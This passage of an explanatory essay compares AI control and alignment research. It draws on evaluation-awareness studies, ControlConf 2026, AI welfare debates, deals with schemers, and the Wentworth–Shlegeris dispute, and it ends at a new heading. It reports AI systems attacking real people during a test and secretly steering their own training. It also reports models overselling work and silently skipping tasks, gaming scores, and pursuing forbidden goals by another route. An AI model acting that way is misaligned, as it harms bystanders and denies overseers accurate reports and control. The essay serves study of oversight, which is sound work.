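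*AI Control*, Redwood Research's summary of its current work, concludes that as models get better at spotting tests, it will be harder to verify that they are trustworthy and more important to limit the damage if they aren't.

### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that models behave well only while people are testing them. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied Gemini in three public sets of test scenarios. In one scenario, a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit, but some data are missing, and the model can report the gaps or invent the figures. When Gemini had clearly worked out that a scenario was artificial, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

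Gemini behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a story. In one run, it described its situation as a classic test of AI ethics, then manipulated the data anyway and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". Google DeepMind did not show that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Two models from other companies usually handled the same scenarios as intended, so Gemini may be unusually inclined to see puzzles.

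OpenAI found a similar pattern by comparing tests with real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to things like warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the explanation was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

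*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the evidence on behaviour mixed. In one study it summarises, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about testing into the written reasoning of openly available models and found little effect on the models' answers.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that models may misbehave in experiments because they are giving researchers what they seem to want, rather than because they are scheming. A schemer should behave better when it suspects a test, but these models misbehaved while aware that they were being tested, even after the researchers told them they were in real use. Training models to be more sycophantic also made them more sensitive to signs of a test. Current methods for examining a model's internal activity could not distinguish sycophancy from scheming.

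All this is strong evidence against reading every reaction to a test as a sign of a hidden plan. It weakens Redwood's argument much less, because that argument depends only on the claim that behaviour in tests is a poor guide to motives. The Gemini results, if anything, extend that claim, since Google DeepMind concluded that alignment tests often cannot set even an upper or a lower limit on a model's rate of misbehaviour in use.

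Better tests would weaken the case for control more directly. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code mainly when it thought it was in a test. They got it to behave in tests as it would in use by adjusting its internal activity. This is encouraging, but a harmless habit planted by researchers is probably easier to expose than a motive a model is trying to hide.

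An incident in July 2026 showed that a company may not be able to rely much on any single explanation of a model's behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were in a test.

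AISI (2026) did not need to settle that disagreement before improving its defences. It concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model inside behaves as expected. This is the reasoning behind control, applied here to a model that nobody had shown to be scheming.

### From a few papers to a conference

In the spring of 2025, control research consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at AISI and Anthropic. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes the changes over the following year. In April 2026, 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended the second ControlConf, a two-day conference that FAR.AI ran with Redwood. As an organiser, FAR.AI has an interest in describing the field as a success, but its account gives specific examples.

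OpenAI uses its most advanced models to monitor its coding agents, and by May it had detected various kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. Anthropic added an "auto mode" to its programming tool Claude Code, in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead, so the user does not have to approve every command. Anthropic and Meta began reporting sabotage tests when they released new models. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave "AI Control" its own heading among the company's safety measures.

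David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to its staff and infrastructure. Redwood had hoped for this kind of outside check in 2024, when it argued that people could agree on standards of evidence more easily for control than for other approaches. Outside review extends to alignment work too. In November the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining the company's alignment tests, as Transluce describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

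As the field grew, some researchers questioned whether a schemer was the right adversary to prepare for. At the conference, Alex Mallen of Redwood discussed "fitness seekers", AIs that care mostly about scoring well on the task in front of them and often take little to satisfy. They might do sloppy work where it is hard to check, let other people manipulate them, or acquire different motives during long use. They would try to seize power only once they were capable enough. Safeguards against a determined saboteur would stop some of these problems, but an AI that did careless safety research could do great harm without ever attacking anything.

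*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects recent examples of models that appeared to scheme but gave well-meaning reasons. GLM-5.3's stated reasons, for instance, included how its actions might affect its own later training and the concern that "dishonest hacks could poison training data". These may not be the real reasons. Even if they are, a company should not want a model to manage its own training in secret, so these cases still call for safeguards.

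Speakers at the conference largely agreed that most of the danger lies ahead. Several used a forecast that gives roughly a one-in-four chance of AI that can automate coding by mid-2028 and of superintelligence by mid-2029. *ControlConf 2026* notes that most current misbehaviour does not come from scheming, so safeguards developed against that misbehaviour may not work on the models that worry the field most. The opening talk also raised the possibility that the main shortage is now companies' willingness to give up some capability for safety, rather than safety techniques.

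## What does each framing assume about the adversary, success and human oversight?

Researchers who worry about fitness seekers want somewhat different safeguards from those who worry about schemers. Differences like this go back to the start of the field. Early writers on capability control, alignment researchers and AI control researchers each had a particular danger in mind, and it shaped what they counted as success and what role they thought humans should play.

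| Framing | Who or what is the adversary? | What counts as success? | What are people for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early capability control | A superintelligence that wants to get out | The AI stays contained | Jailers, who decide what goes in and out |
| Alignment | A badly chosen or badly learned goal | The AI tries to do what people want | A source of information about goals |
| AI control agenda | A model not far beyond human ability that may be scheming | The AI can't cause a catastrophe before its developers catch it | Scarce, trusted reviewers |

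The rows overlap in practice. Bostrom discussed boxes and motives in the same chapter, and Redwood expects companies to need both alignment and control.

### The adversary

Vinge and Bostrom imagined an opponent so capable that almost any contact with it was dangerous. The sensible response is to give it almost no access to anything, which is what "boxing" suggests to most people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conceded on AXRP that one could rename control "boxing", but he thought the name would mislead. He has in mind AIs roughly comparable to people, with fairly broad access to tools because they could not do much work without it. A company using such AIs depends less on isolating them and more on monitoring what they do.

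Alignment has no opponent in this sense, because the danger is a mistake in the goal and goes away once designers fix it. Alignment researchers therefore have to ask where bad motives come from, which is hard to study. Greenblatt pointed out that nobody knows exactly how AIs represent intentions or what would change them, so it is unclear whether better feedback in training makes a model more or less likely to act against its developers. Control researchers avoid the question by assuming a model has bad motives and testing what it could do.

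Assuming the worst also leaves some risks less well covered. Greenblatt wants the people who test safeguards to look for the best plan an AI could follow, just as cryptographers look for the best attack on a code without considering the attacker's psychology. This approach covers any AI that aims at a catastrophe, whatever its reasons, but much less of what a fitness seeker might do. Greenblatt lists sabotaged research among the threats, and checks that catch deliberate sabotage should also catch some work that is merely sloppy. But a company that judges its safeguards only by whether they prevent a sudden disaster could miss a slow decline in the quality of its safety research.

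### Success

How good an AI's motives have to be depends on how well people could handle the AI if those motives were slightly wrong. If nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence, its goals would have to be almost perfect. In a 2025 series of essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the strictest version of this standard "complete alignment", which requires superintelligent AIs to fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. He traces interest in this standard to a belief that a superintelligence would pursue its long-term goals without restraint, so that even a small error in them would ruin the future.

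Carlsmith takes very little of that story for granted and sets a lower standard. In his sense, people solve the alignment problem if they build superintelligent agents and can get the main benefits from them without a "loss of control", in which AIs acting against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. The solution doesn't have to last forever or work for every more powerful AI that follows, because people could ask their safe superintelligence for help with those problems. He uses "handling" the problem for a weaker outcome, which the early writers on containment would have welcomed, where people build superintelligent agents but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, or under severe restrictions.

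Under the control agenda, it is a success if a scheming model never finds an opportunity or is caught in time, but this doesn't guarantee safety. Greenblatt estimated that even if a company had its AIs under control and had seen no evidence that they were egregiously misaligned, the existential risk would be about 5% over the period in which companies use AIs of that level. He called this a pretty big number, though much better than doing nothing.

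### What people contribute

Bostrom's gatekeeper has the simple job of letting very little through. The gatekeeper doesn't need to understand the AI's plans or know much about human values, but must be nearly impossible to persuade. That would be hard for anyone, because the AI has to succeed only once.

Alignment research assumes that people supply the AI's goal. The robot in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone because the person knows something about the goal that it doesn't, and InstructGPT was trained on OpenAI contractors' rankings of its answers. People can give an AI the wrong goal even when no one is manipulating them. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the AI learns to sound confident.

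In control research, people are valuable largely because they are not suspected of being scheming AIs. Redwood Research counts both people and models too weak to scheme as "trusted" labour, but human labour is very scarce. Greenblatt suggested imagining that people review about 0.1% of an AI's actions. For example, if a company's agents took a million actions a day and each review took five minutes, reviewing 0.1% of the actions would keep about ten people busy full time, and reviewing 10% would take about a thousand.

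Delay is a problem even when there are enough reviewers. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* describes a system that spots a bad action quickly but has to wait until the next morning for a person to look at the warning. Trusted AIs could help with both problems because they are cheaper and faster than people, but they will be weaker than the AI they check. If that gap becomes too large, neither the trusted AIs nor the people will understand what they are reviewing.

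Alignment and control researchers both try to extend human judgement through scalable oversight, but they differ in how much an occasional error matters. A few bad ratings among thousands of good ones add only a little noise to training, while a single missed action by a model in use might cause serious damage. Redwood therefore expects that researchers will have to adapt these methods to withstand AIs that collude against their overseers.

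### "It wouldn't" and "it couldn't"

Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons for thinking that an AI is safe. One is that it wouldn't do anything terrible, and the other is that it couldn't without getting caught. They match Redwood's two lines of defence, so Redwood's multiplication becomes

risk = P(misaligned) × P(harm succeeds if misaligned)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 30% chance of being misaligned and that a misaligned model has a 50% chance of causing serious harm.

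| | P(misaligned) | P(harm succeeds if misaligned) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Better alignment | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Better control | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0375 |
| Stronger model, same safeguards | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |

Halving either factor halves the risk, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer alignment or control. The choice depends on which factor is easier to reduce and on whether anyone can verify the reduction. Redwood's argument relies heavily on verification. The probability of misalignment can't exceed 1, so if a company shows that a misaligned model would succeed at most 25% of the time, it knows the risk is at most 25%, even if it knows nothing about the model's motives. A reliable test of motives would also give an upper bound on the risk, but Redwood knew of no such test.

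In the last row, a company switches to a stronger model and keeps its old safeguards. The new model is no more likely to be misaligned, but the risk almost doubles. Alignment also becomes more valuable. Cutting the chance of misalignment by ten percentage points now removes 9.5 points of risk, up from 5 before the switch.

The formula omits several sources of harm. A person can misuse a perfectly obedient AI, and a well-meaning AI can make a terrible mistake. A company that brings both factors close to zero could still be harmed by an AI that a careless rival builds.

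The factors also depend on each other. Multiplying them is still correct, because the second is the chance of harm given misalignment, but reducing one can raise the other. Greenblatt gives the example of adversarial training, in which developers tempt a model to misbehave and then train it not to. The model might become aligned, or it might only become better at hiding. Suppose that the 30% chance of misalignment is made up of a 15% chance of a clumsy schemer, which would succeed one time in ten, and a 15% chance of a careful one, which would succeed nine times in ten:

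0.15 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.15

If the training reforms every clumsy schemer and no careful one, the chance of misalignment falls by half. But the remaining risk is

0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135

which is only a tenth lower than before. A company that looked only at how often it caught its models misbehaving would think it had done much better than that.

### Most research serves both aims

Adversarial training can also serve either purpose. An alignment researcher who catches a model misbehaving would try to train the misbehaviour away, while a control researcher would treat the discovery as a reason to stop and decide whether to keep using the model.

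Rohin Shah, who had started the *Alignment Newsletter*, made this point more generally in 2024, in an online discussion about whether more researchers should work on control. He thought a few projects clearly belonged to one side, such as the theory of debate between AIs (alignment) and keeping a model off the internet (control). But most of his examples could be either, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), models that criticise other models' work, and tests of dangerous abilities. He thought the distinction made sense for a company choosing which plan to carry out, but companies had said very little publicly about such plans.

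Greenblatt largely agreed. He did not think it very productive to sort research projects into alignment and control, and said the categories were meant to sort reasons for believing an AI is safe. He also guessed that about 20% of all AI safety work, and perhaps 30% of safety work inside AI companies, should aim at a case for safety that does not depend on understanding a model's internal workings. Shah liked control research and wanted more of it, but thought the post under discussion recommended it too strongly.

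Shah was right about the projects. A method for reading a model's goals would be useful both to someone training the model and to someone guarding against it. But how good the method has to be depends on why it is used. During training, a tool that usually detects bad motives is helpful. A company that relies on the same tool as a safeguard also has to know how often it would miss a model that is trying to hide from it. Greenblatt therefore wanted researchers working on debate and similar methods to think about control explicitly and sometimes adjust their work.

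### Motives and options together

The formula treats misalignment as something a model either has or lacks. Carlsmith thinks discussion of alignment concentrates too much on such extremes. Few people would be safe with unlimited power, but most don't need to be locked up. He distinguishes motivation control (shaping what an AI wants) from option control (shaping what it can choose). Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult to commit.

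In Carlsmith's framework, an AI compares its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. It considers how likely the plan is to succeed, how much it wants the power, how bad failure would be, and whether it dislikes anything it would have to do along the way. Carlsmith gives no numbers, but suppose that an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and carrying on with its job at 50. If it expects to succeed 60% of the time, trying is worth

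0.6 × 100 = 60

so it tries. Its developers could cut its chance of success to 30%, which reduces the value of trying to 30. They could also give it a dislike of deceiving people. If the plan requires deception and the dislike costs it 20 points, trying is worth 40. Even half-measures can work in combination. With a 55% chance of success and a dislike worth 10 points, trying is worth 45, and the AI carries on with its job.

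Each of these steps changes what the AI does without making it fully trustworthy or completely harmless. They also show why the two factors in the risk formula are hard to separate. A safeguard that looks strong may deter a misaligned AI from testing it, and an AI with only slightly bad motives may become dangerous when it gets an easy opportunity.

The balance changes for an AI that could take over easily and in many ways. Its chance of success would be close to 1, and it could probably find a route it didn't mind taking. Trying would then be worth nearly 100, and its developers could offer it almost nothing better. Carlsmith therefore expects option control to help most with AIs that are not yet superintelligent, and recommends that developers pursue both kinds of control as fully as they can.

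### Is controllability a separate property?

A company may also want to know whether an AI will stop when someone tells it to. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) call this property controllability, and argue in *Position* that it complements alignment and deserves separate tests. A system is controllable if people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it is running, and it works normally otherwise. Corrigibility is similar, but concerns what the AI is willing to accept. Li and colleagues want the surrounding system to enforce commands whether or not the AI accepts them, to keep enforcing them over a long task, and to record what happened.

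Researchers tested agents on 900 risky tasks, each with a safety condition and a behaviour the agent was not supposed to complete. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 continued towards the forbidden goal in 63% of them. Two kinds of safety add-on reduced this only to 58% and 59%. The agents often acknowledged a restriction and added cautious language, then made progress towards the same goal by another route.

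These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because Li and colleagues built the tasks with methods for tricking models into misbehaving. They are also weak evidence that controllability is separate from alignment, because the agents could read the safety conditions and a better-motivated agent could have obeyed them. Li and colleagues describe their proposed system as a design target and did not build it.

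Li and colleagues' conceptual argument is stronger. They argue that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability matters when that default turns out to be inadequate or people disagree about it. This is their reply to critics who might say that better alignment will solve the problem, since an AI that wanted to do what its operators want would stop when they asked. A company needs some way to stop an AI that it has misjudged, and has to decide who may use it. Li and colleagues list that decision among the difficulties, along with the losses from interrupting useful work.

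### Does distrust wrong the AI?

Yudkowsky objected in 2001 that treating AIs as likely enemies was a bad way to make friendly ones. More recent critics worry that it could also be unfair to the AIs. Robert Long directs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI well-being. In Platformer's *Inside the debate over AI consciousness*, he compares people's relationship with AI to the story of Frankenstein, because people create things and then start "immediately hating them and fearing them".

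If AIs have interests of their own, the objection applies to alignment too. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that makes a computer emulation of a human brain from scans of thousands of volunteers. The emulation, Emma, is at first too incoherent to have clear beliefs or desires, but she eventually comes to think coherently. To make her safe, the company confines her, watches her and changes her goals. Most people would think it very wrong to do this to a human being, and Bradley and Saad argue that similar wrongs could occur in aligning the successors of today's language models. They do not say that ethical alignment is impossible, but they want to delay creating such systems until people have resolved the problem.

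Emma's confinement and surveillance are what other researchers would call control. Changing her goals is alignment, and may be the greater intrusion. Moret (2025), in *AI Welfare Risks*, also criticises both approaches, arguing that behavioural restrictions and reinforcement learning could each harm AIs that have welfare. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, calls identifying this tension between safety and welfare the literature's sharpest conceptual contribution. Carlsmith admits that if AIs matter morally, nearly every technique in his essays raises disturbing questions. He still thinks it better, on balance, for people to know how to stop AIs from seizing power, but he treats when they should use that ability as a separate question.

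Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, answered the charge on AXRP by saying that the adversarial attitude is at least partly a method. His best guess was that models will not scheme and will deserve people's trust, but researchers talk about hostile models to show that people would be safe even if he was wrong. He didn't think control made things much worse for AIs than other approaches to safety. But he called humanity's approach to AI rights "objectively unacceptably sloppy" and saw perhaps a couple of percent chance of a moral catastrophe drastically worse than factory farming.

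Greenblatt thought that the comparison with slavery depends on whether an AI wants something other than the work it is doing. It may not, in which case nobody is overriding its wishes, though it could still suffer. If it does, people can ask it about those wishes. Shlegeris argued that a model able to notice and act on a good opportunity to seize power must also be able to understand a question about whether it accepts its situation.

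This argument has a gap, because a schemer might claim to be content in order to avoid exposure. It also doesn't help an AI that has feelings but no control over what it says, which Greenblatt compared to a helpless prisoner. He called that a serious ethical problem, but pointed out that ordinary alignment training could leave such an AI in the same position. He also thought that using an AI would be much harder to justify once people had discovered that its preferences conflicted with theirs.

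Successful alignment could remove much of the conflict. An AI that enjoyed its work and wanted what its operators wanted would have little to complain about, although some people would find it disturbing to create such a mind on purpose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Long said he did not expect alignment to go that well. If alignment only partly works, some AIs will have wishes that their developers don't share, and the safeguards will frustrate those wishes.

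Others deny that we must choose between protecting people and protecting AIs. The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts real tensions but argues that many of the best measures would help both, such as understanding what an AI wants. According to the forum post *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?*, the researcher Carl Shulman has argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AIs. That is plausible, since an AI that seized power might not care about other AIs. It is a good reason to prevent a takeover, but it doesn't justify every restriction on AIs that would never have attempted one.

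### Could people make agreements with AIs?

If an AI has goals of its own, people could offer it something in return for cooperation. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Shlegeris, Julian Stastny and Olli Järviniemi describe an AI company in March 2028 that has automated its software engineering and does not know whether its model is scheming. They acknowledge that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse a deal. A weaker schemer, though, may have no better choice than to reveal its misalignment in return for payment.

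Carlsmith notes that an offer of this kind depends only on the AI having preferences that a reward can influence, not on whether the AI is conscious. But Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that people can hardly discuss such deals without thinking of the AI as a creature that wants things, and that the same uncertainty surrounds AI welfare.

It is hard to know what to offer an AI that is hiding its goals. Carlsmith suggests things that would be useful for almost any goal, such as computing power or some influence over the AI's future training. He advises much more caution about punishing AIs that misbehave, for moral and practical reasons.

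The hardest part may be getting the AI to believe the offer, and here the critics of distrust have a strong point. Control works partly by keeping an AI unsure of what is real. Redwood wants an AI to meet so many fake opportunities to misbehave that it can't recognise a real one, and an honest offer could look like one more fake. Researchers have already made AIs false offers in experiments. In the earlier illustration, the AI valued its job at 50 and an attempt to seize power at 60. An extra reward worth 30 would raise the value of cooperating to 80, which is easily enough. But if the AI thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will pay, cooperating is worth

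50 + 0.2 × 30 = 56

and it tries to seize power anyway.

Companies could keep some of their credibility with an AI by limiting where they deceive it. Carlsmith proposes a channel for serious communication with the AI that is never used for tests or tricks. A company could also build a public record of keeping its promises. The AI would still have to believe that the channel and the record were genuine, which is harder when its developers choose nearly everything it sees.

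Smaller promises require less trust. In 2024 Shlegeris suggested offering AIs a share of the company that employs them, which they would receive ten years later if better methods of analysis showed that they had behaved well. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, a company could promise an AI some computing time for reporting a hidden flaw in its code, and provide that time as soon as an engineer had found the flaw.

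## Does control research reduce the main risk or postpone it?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that control could work as intended and still have little effect on whether humanity survives AI. He accepts that an AI of roughly human ability might scheme, and thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible estimate of its chance of succeeding. But he expects most of the danger to come from the much stronger systems that follow.

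### Slop instead of scheming

Wentworth starts with a simplified future in which companies first build an AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research, and later build a superintelligence. He thinks the superintelligence would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody had already solved some hard technical problems. Control researchers hope people can safely use the earlier AIs for much of that work. Wentworth agrees that this is the most important use for them, but he expects them to do it badly even if none is scheming.

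In the failure he considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks its new AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine but is wrong. The team can't properly test the answer without building a superintelligence. The team concludes that it has solved the problem, and the company goes ahead and builds one.

Wentworth thinks the obvious precautions could easily fail. If the team asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, the AI may give arguments that satisfy these particular researchers, which is much easier than finding a real solution. A sycophantic AI might assure them that their favourite ideas will work. Someone might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its answer would still be wrong. Safeguards against a hostile AI don't help in these cases, because the AI isn't trying to get past them.

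A more gradual path to superintelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. People would have to get each generation of AI to help align the next, and the last generation before superintelligence would still have to solve the original problem.

### Where Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree

Buck Shlegeris replied in the comments that Wentworth had described the main limits of control reasonably well, but had not persuaded him that control should get less than about 20% of all safety research. Shlegeris had argued earlier that scheming is the main plausible source of catastrophe from the first AIs that are either extremely useful or substantially dangerous. He thought that preventing such AIs from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a huge scale, would be good in almost any scenario. He admitted that he had never justified a numerical estimate of control's importance in detail.

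Shlegeris also thought that control covered more than Wentworth allowed. He included getting useful research out of an AI that is scheming, though Redwood had mostly studied sudden catastrophes because they were simpler. He was keen for people to work on getting good research out of an AI that isn't scheming, but he did not count that as a control problem. The control agenda therefore did not cover Wentworth's worry that an AI could produce poor research without scheming.

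Other commenters thought Wentworth had set the early AIs too hard a task. In their view, these AIs need only help build somewhat more capable AIs that people could trust to take over safety research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. One critic pointed out that this easier target raises difficult research questions of its own, such as how anyone would know that an AI had become trustworthy enough for people to stop monitoring it.

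Companies could also use controlled AIs to build superintelligence sooner. Suppose alignment would take 30 years at today's speed and superintelligence 10. If AIs make research on both ten times faster, alignment takes three years and superintelligence one, so alignment still comes too late. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to most safety plans that don't include a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Redwood Research had urged companies not to build wildly superintelligent AIs while weaker ones could solve the critical problems.

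About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in the early AIs to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems. For example, reading a model's written reasoning might be enough to catch it, or scheming AIs might fail to cooperate with each other. Shlegeris expects scheming to be a serious problem at that stage, and thinks slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. That seems right, because researchers who are used to careless mistakes would find deliberate ones harder to notice.

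### How well do AIs do alignment research?

By 2026, researchers could test part of Wentworth's prediction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of nine Claude agents a stand-in for the problem of supervising a superintelligence. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Their score was the share of the gap between the two models that they closed:

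(trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. If the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, these scores would correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 79%.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspected they had not adapted the method well enough. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics test, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was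 often the correct one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on those that worked. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

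The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods for each fault and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

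Wentworth's series of AIs works only if each generation can align a stronger one. Anthropic tried this on a small scale by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on the index that Chen and colleagues used to compare their abilities, so Sonnet was working on a model only slightly stronger than itself.

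The agents in all these experiments had a score to improve, but the alignment team in Wentworth's story doesn't have one. When a commenter asked whether people would notice slop by testing AIs on problems with checkable answers, Wentworth replied that AIs would make real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the results and still produce slop in alignment. The 2026 experiments show that some alignment problems are checkable too. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and another version of their paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

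The evidence is less encouraging for tasks without a good score. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he used in early 2026, often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped before finishing, especially on difficult tasks that were hard to check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the experiments in an earlier paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he asked directly whether it had done everything, it typically said that it hadn't. A second AI used as a reviewer sometimes accepted the first one's exaggerations.

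These are one researcher's impressions of models that have since been replaced, and he was pushing them close to their limits. Greenblatt saw a 70% chance that companies would greatly reduce these problems within a year, but he thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. He now expects that when AIs first do all AI research, the biggest safety problem will probably be poor work that looks good.

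Greenblatt calls this concern pretty similar to Wentworth's, though he is more optimistic that some company employees will notice the problem and that people can reduce it. This is a significant concession from one of the researchers who launched the control agenda. He still worries about scheming, and would worry much more if AIs started to reason or store memories in a form that people can't read, which he thinks is likely to happen before they fully automate AI research. That change would also give Wentworth less reason to hope that people could catch scheming by reading a model's reasoning.

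*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why human checking may not solve the problem. If training rewards an AI for research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Scientists in most fields can correct such mistakes later, when an experiment fails or a machine breaks, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may not be able to.

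Even correct research can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that a company has ten studies of a new model, each with a one-in-five chance of missing the fact that it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that ruins them all. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 5%. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share such weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and do not measure how often this happens, but producing more research would not fix the problem by itself.

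Chen and colleagues also took some control-style precautions. They kept the final test out of their agents' reach and used another AI to monitor the agents' work. They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, and reported no methods from those attempts. The agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. But the precautions were useful even without scheming, so Wentworth's claim that control research deals only with scheming is a little too strong.

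### A model with two stages

One commenter put numbers on Wentworth's two stages and concluded that both kinds of research deserved billions of dollars. If *r*₁ is the risk of catastrophe from the early AIs and *r*₂ is the risk from superintelligence, then

chance of survival = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂)

The commenter supposed that the first risk is 10% and the second is 99%, and compared two ways to spend an extra billion dollars:

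| | First risk | Second risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 10% | 99% | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% |

Spending on control raises the chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that is four million lives on average, so the commenter had a good case for funding it. But the table supports Wentworth on priorities, because spending on alignment adds 18 times as much. Even perfect control would raise the chance of survival only to 1%.

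The commenter assumed that spending a billion dollars on either stage roughly doubles the odds of surviving it. At the first stage, the odds rise from 9:1 to 18:1, which leaves a risk of about 5%. At the second, they rise from 1:99 to 2:99, which leaves a risk of about 98%.

The same assumption can favour control. Suppose that the first risk is 30% and the second is 20%, so that the chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Spending on control changes the odds of surviving the first stage from 7 to 3 to 14 to 3, a probability of 14/17. Spending on alignment changes the odds at the second stage from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9. The results are

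control: 14/17 × 0.8 ≈ 66%

alignment: 0.7 × 8/9 ≈ 62%

In general, if the chance of surviving a stage is *s*, doubling the odds multiplies that chance by

2 / (1 + *s*)

This is close to 2 when survival is very unlikely and close to 1 when it is nearly certain, so the money does more good at the riskier stage. People who think the early AIs are the greater danger should therefore spend it on control, and people who share Wentworth's view of superintelligence should spend it on alignment. They can't use the model to work out who is right about the risks.

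It also assumes that progress takes equal effort at both stages. Redwood thought that control needed no fundamental breakthroughs. If that means control takes less work, it could be the better use of effort even when the second risk is somewhat larger.

A more serious omission is that the model treats the two stages as independent, although the main reason for controlling the early AIs is to use their work later. If control stops them from sabotaging alignment research, it reduces the second risk too. In the commenter's example, suppose that the billion dollars for control cuts the first risk to 5% and also cuts the second to 98%. The chance of survival is then

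0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%

which is slightly better than spending the money on alignment. People might also decide not to enter the second stage so soon. A commenter who returned to Wentworth's post a year later thought that the early AIs could help produce convincing evidence of the danger, and that companies would be more careful if they believed it.

### Could control prevent useful warnings?

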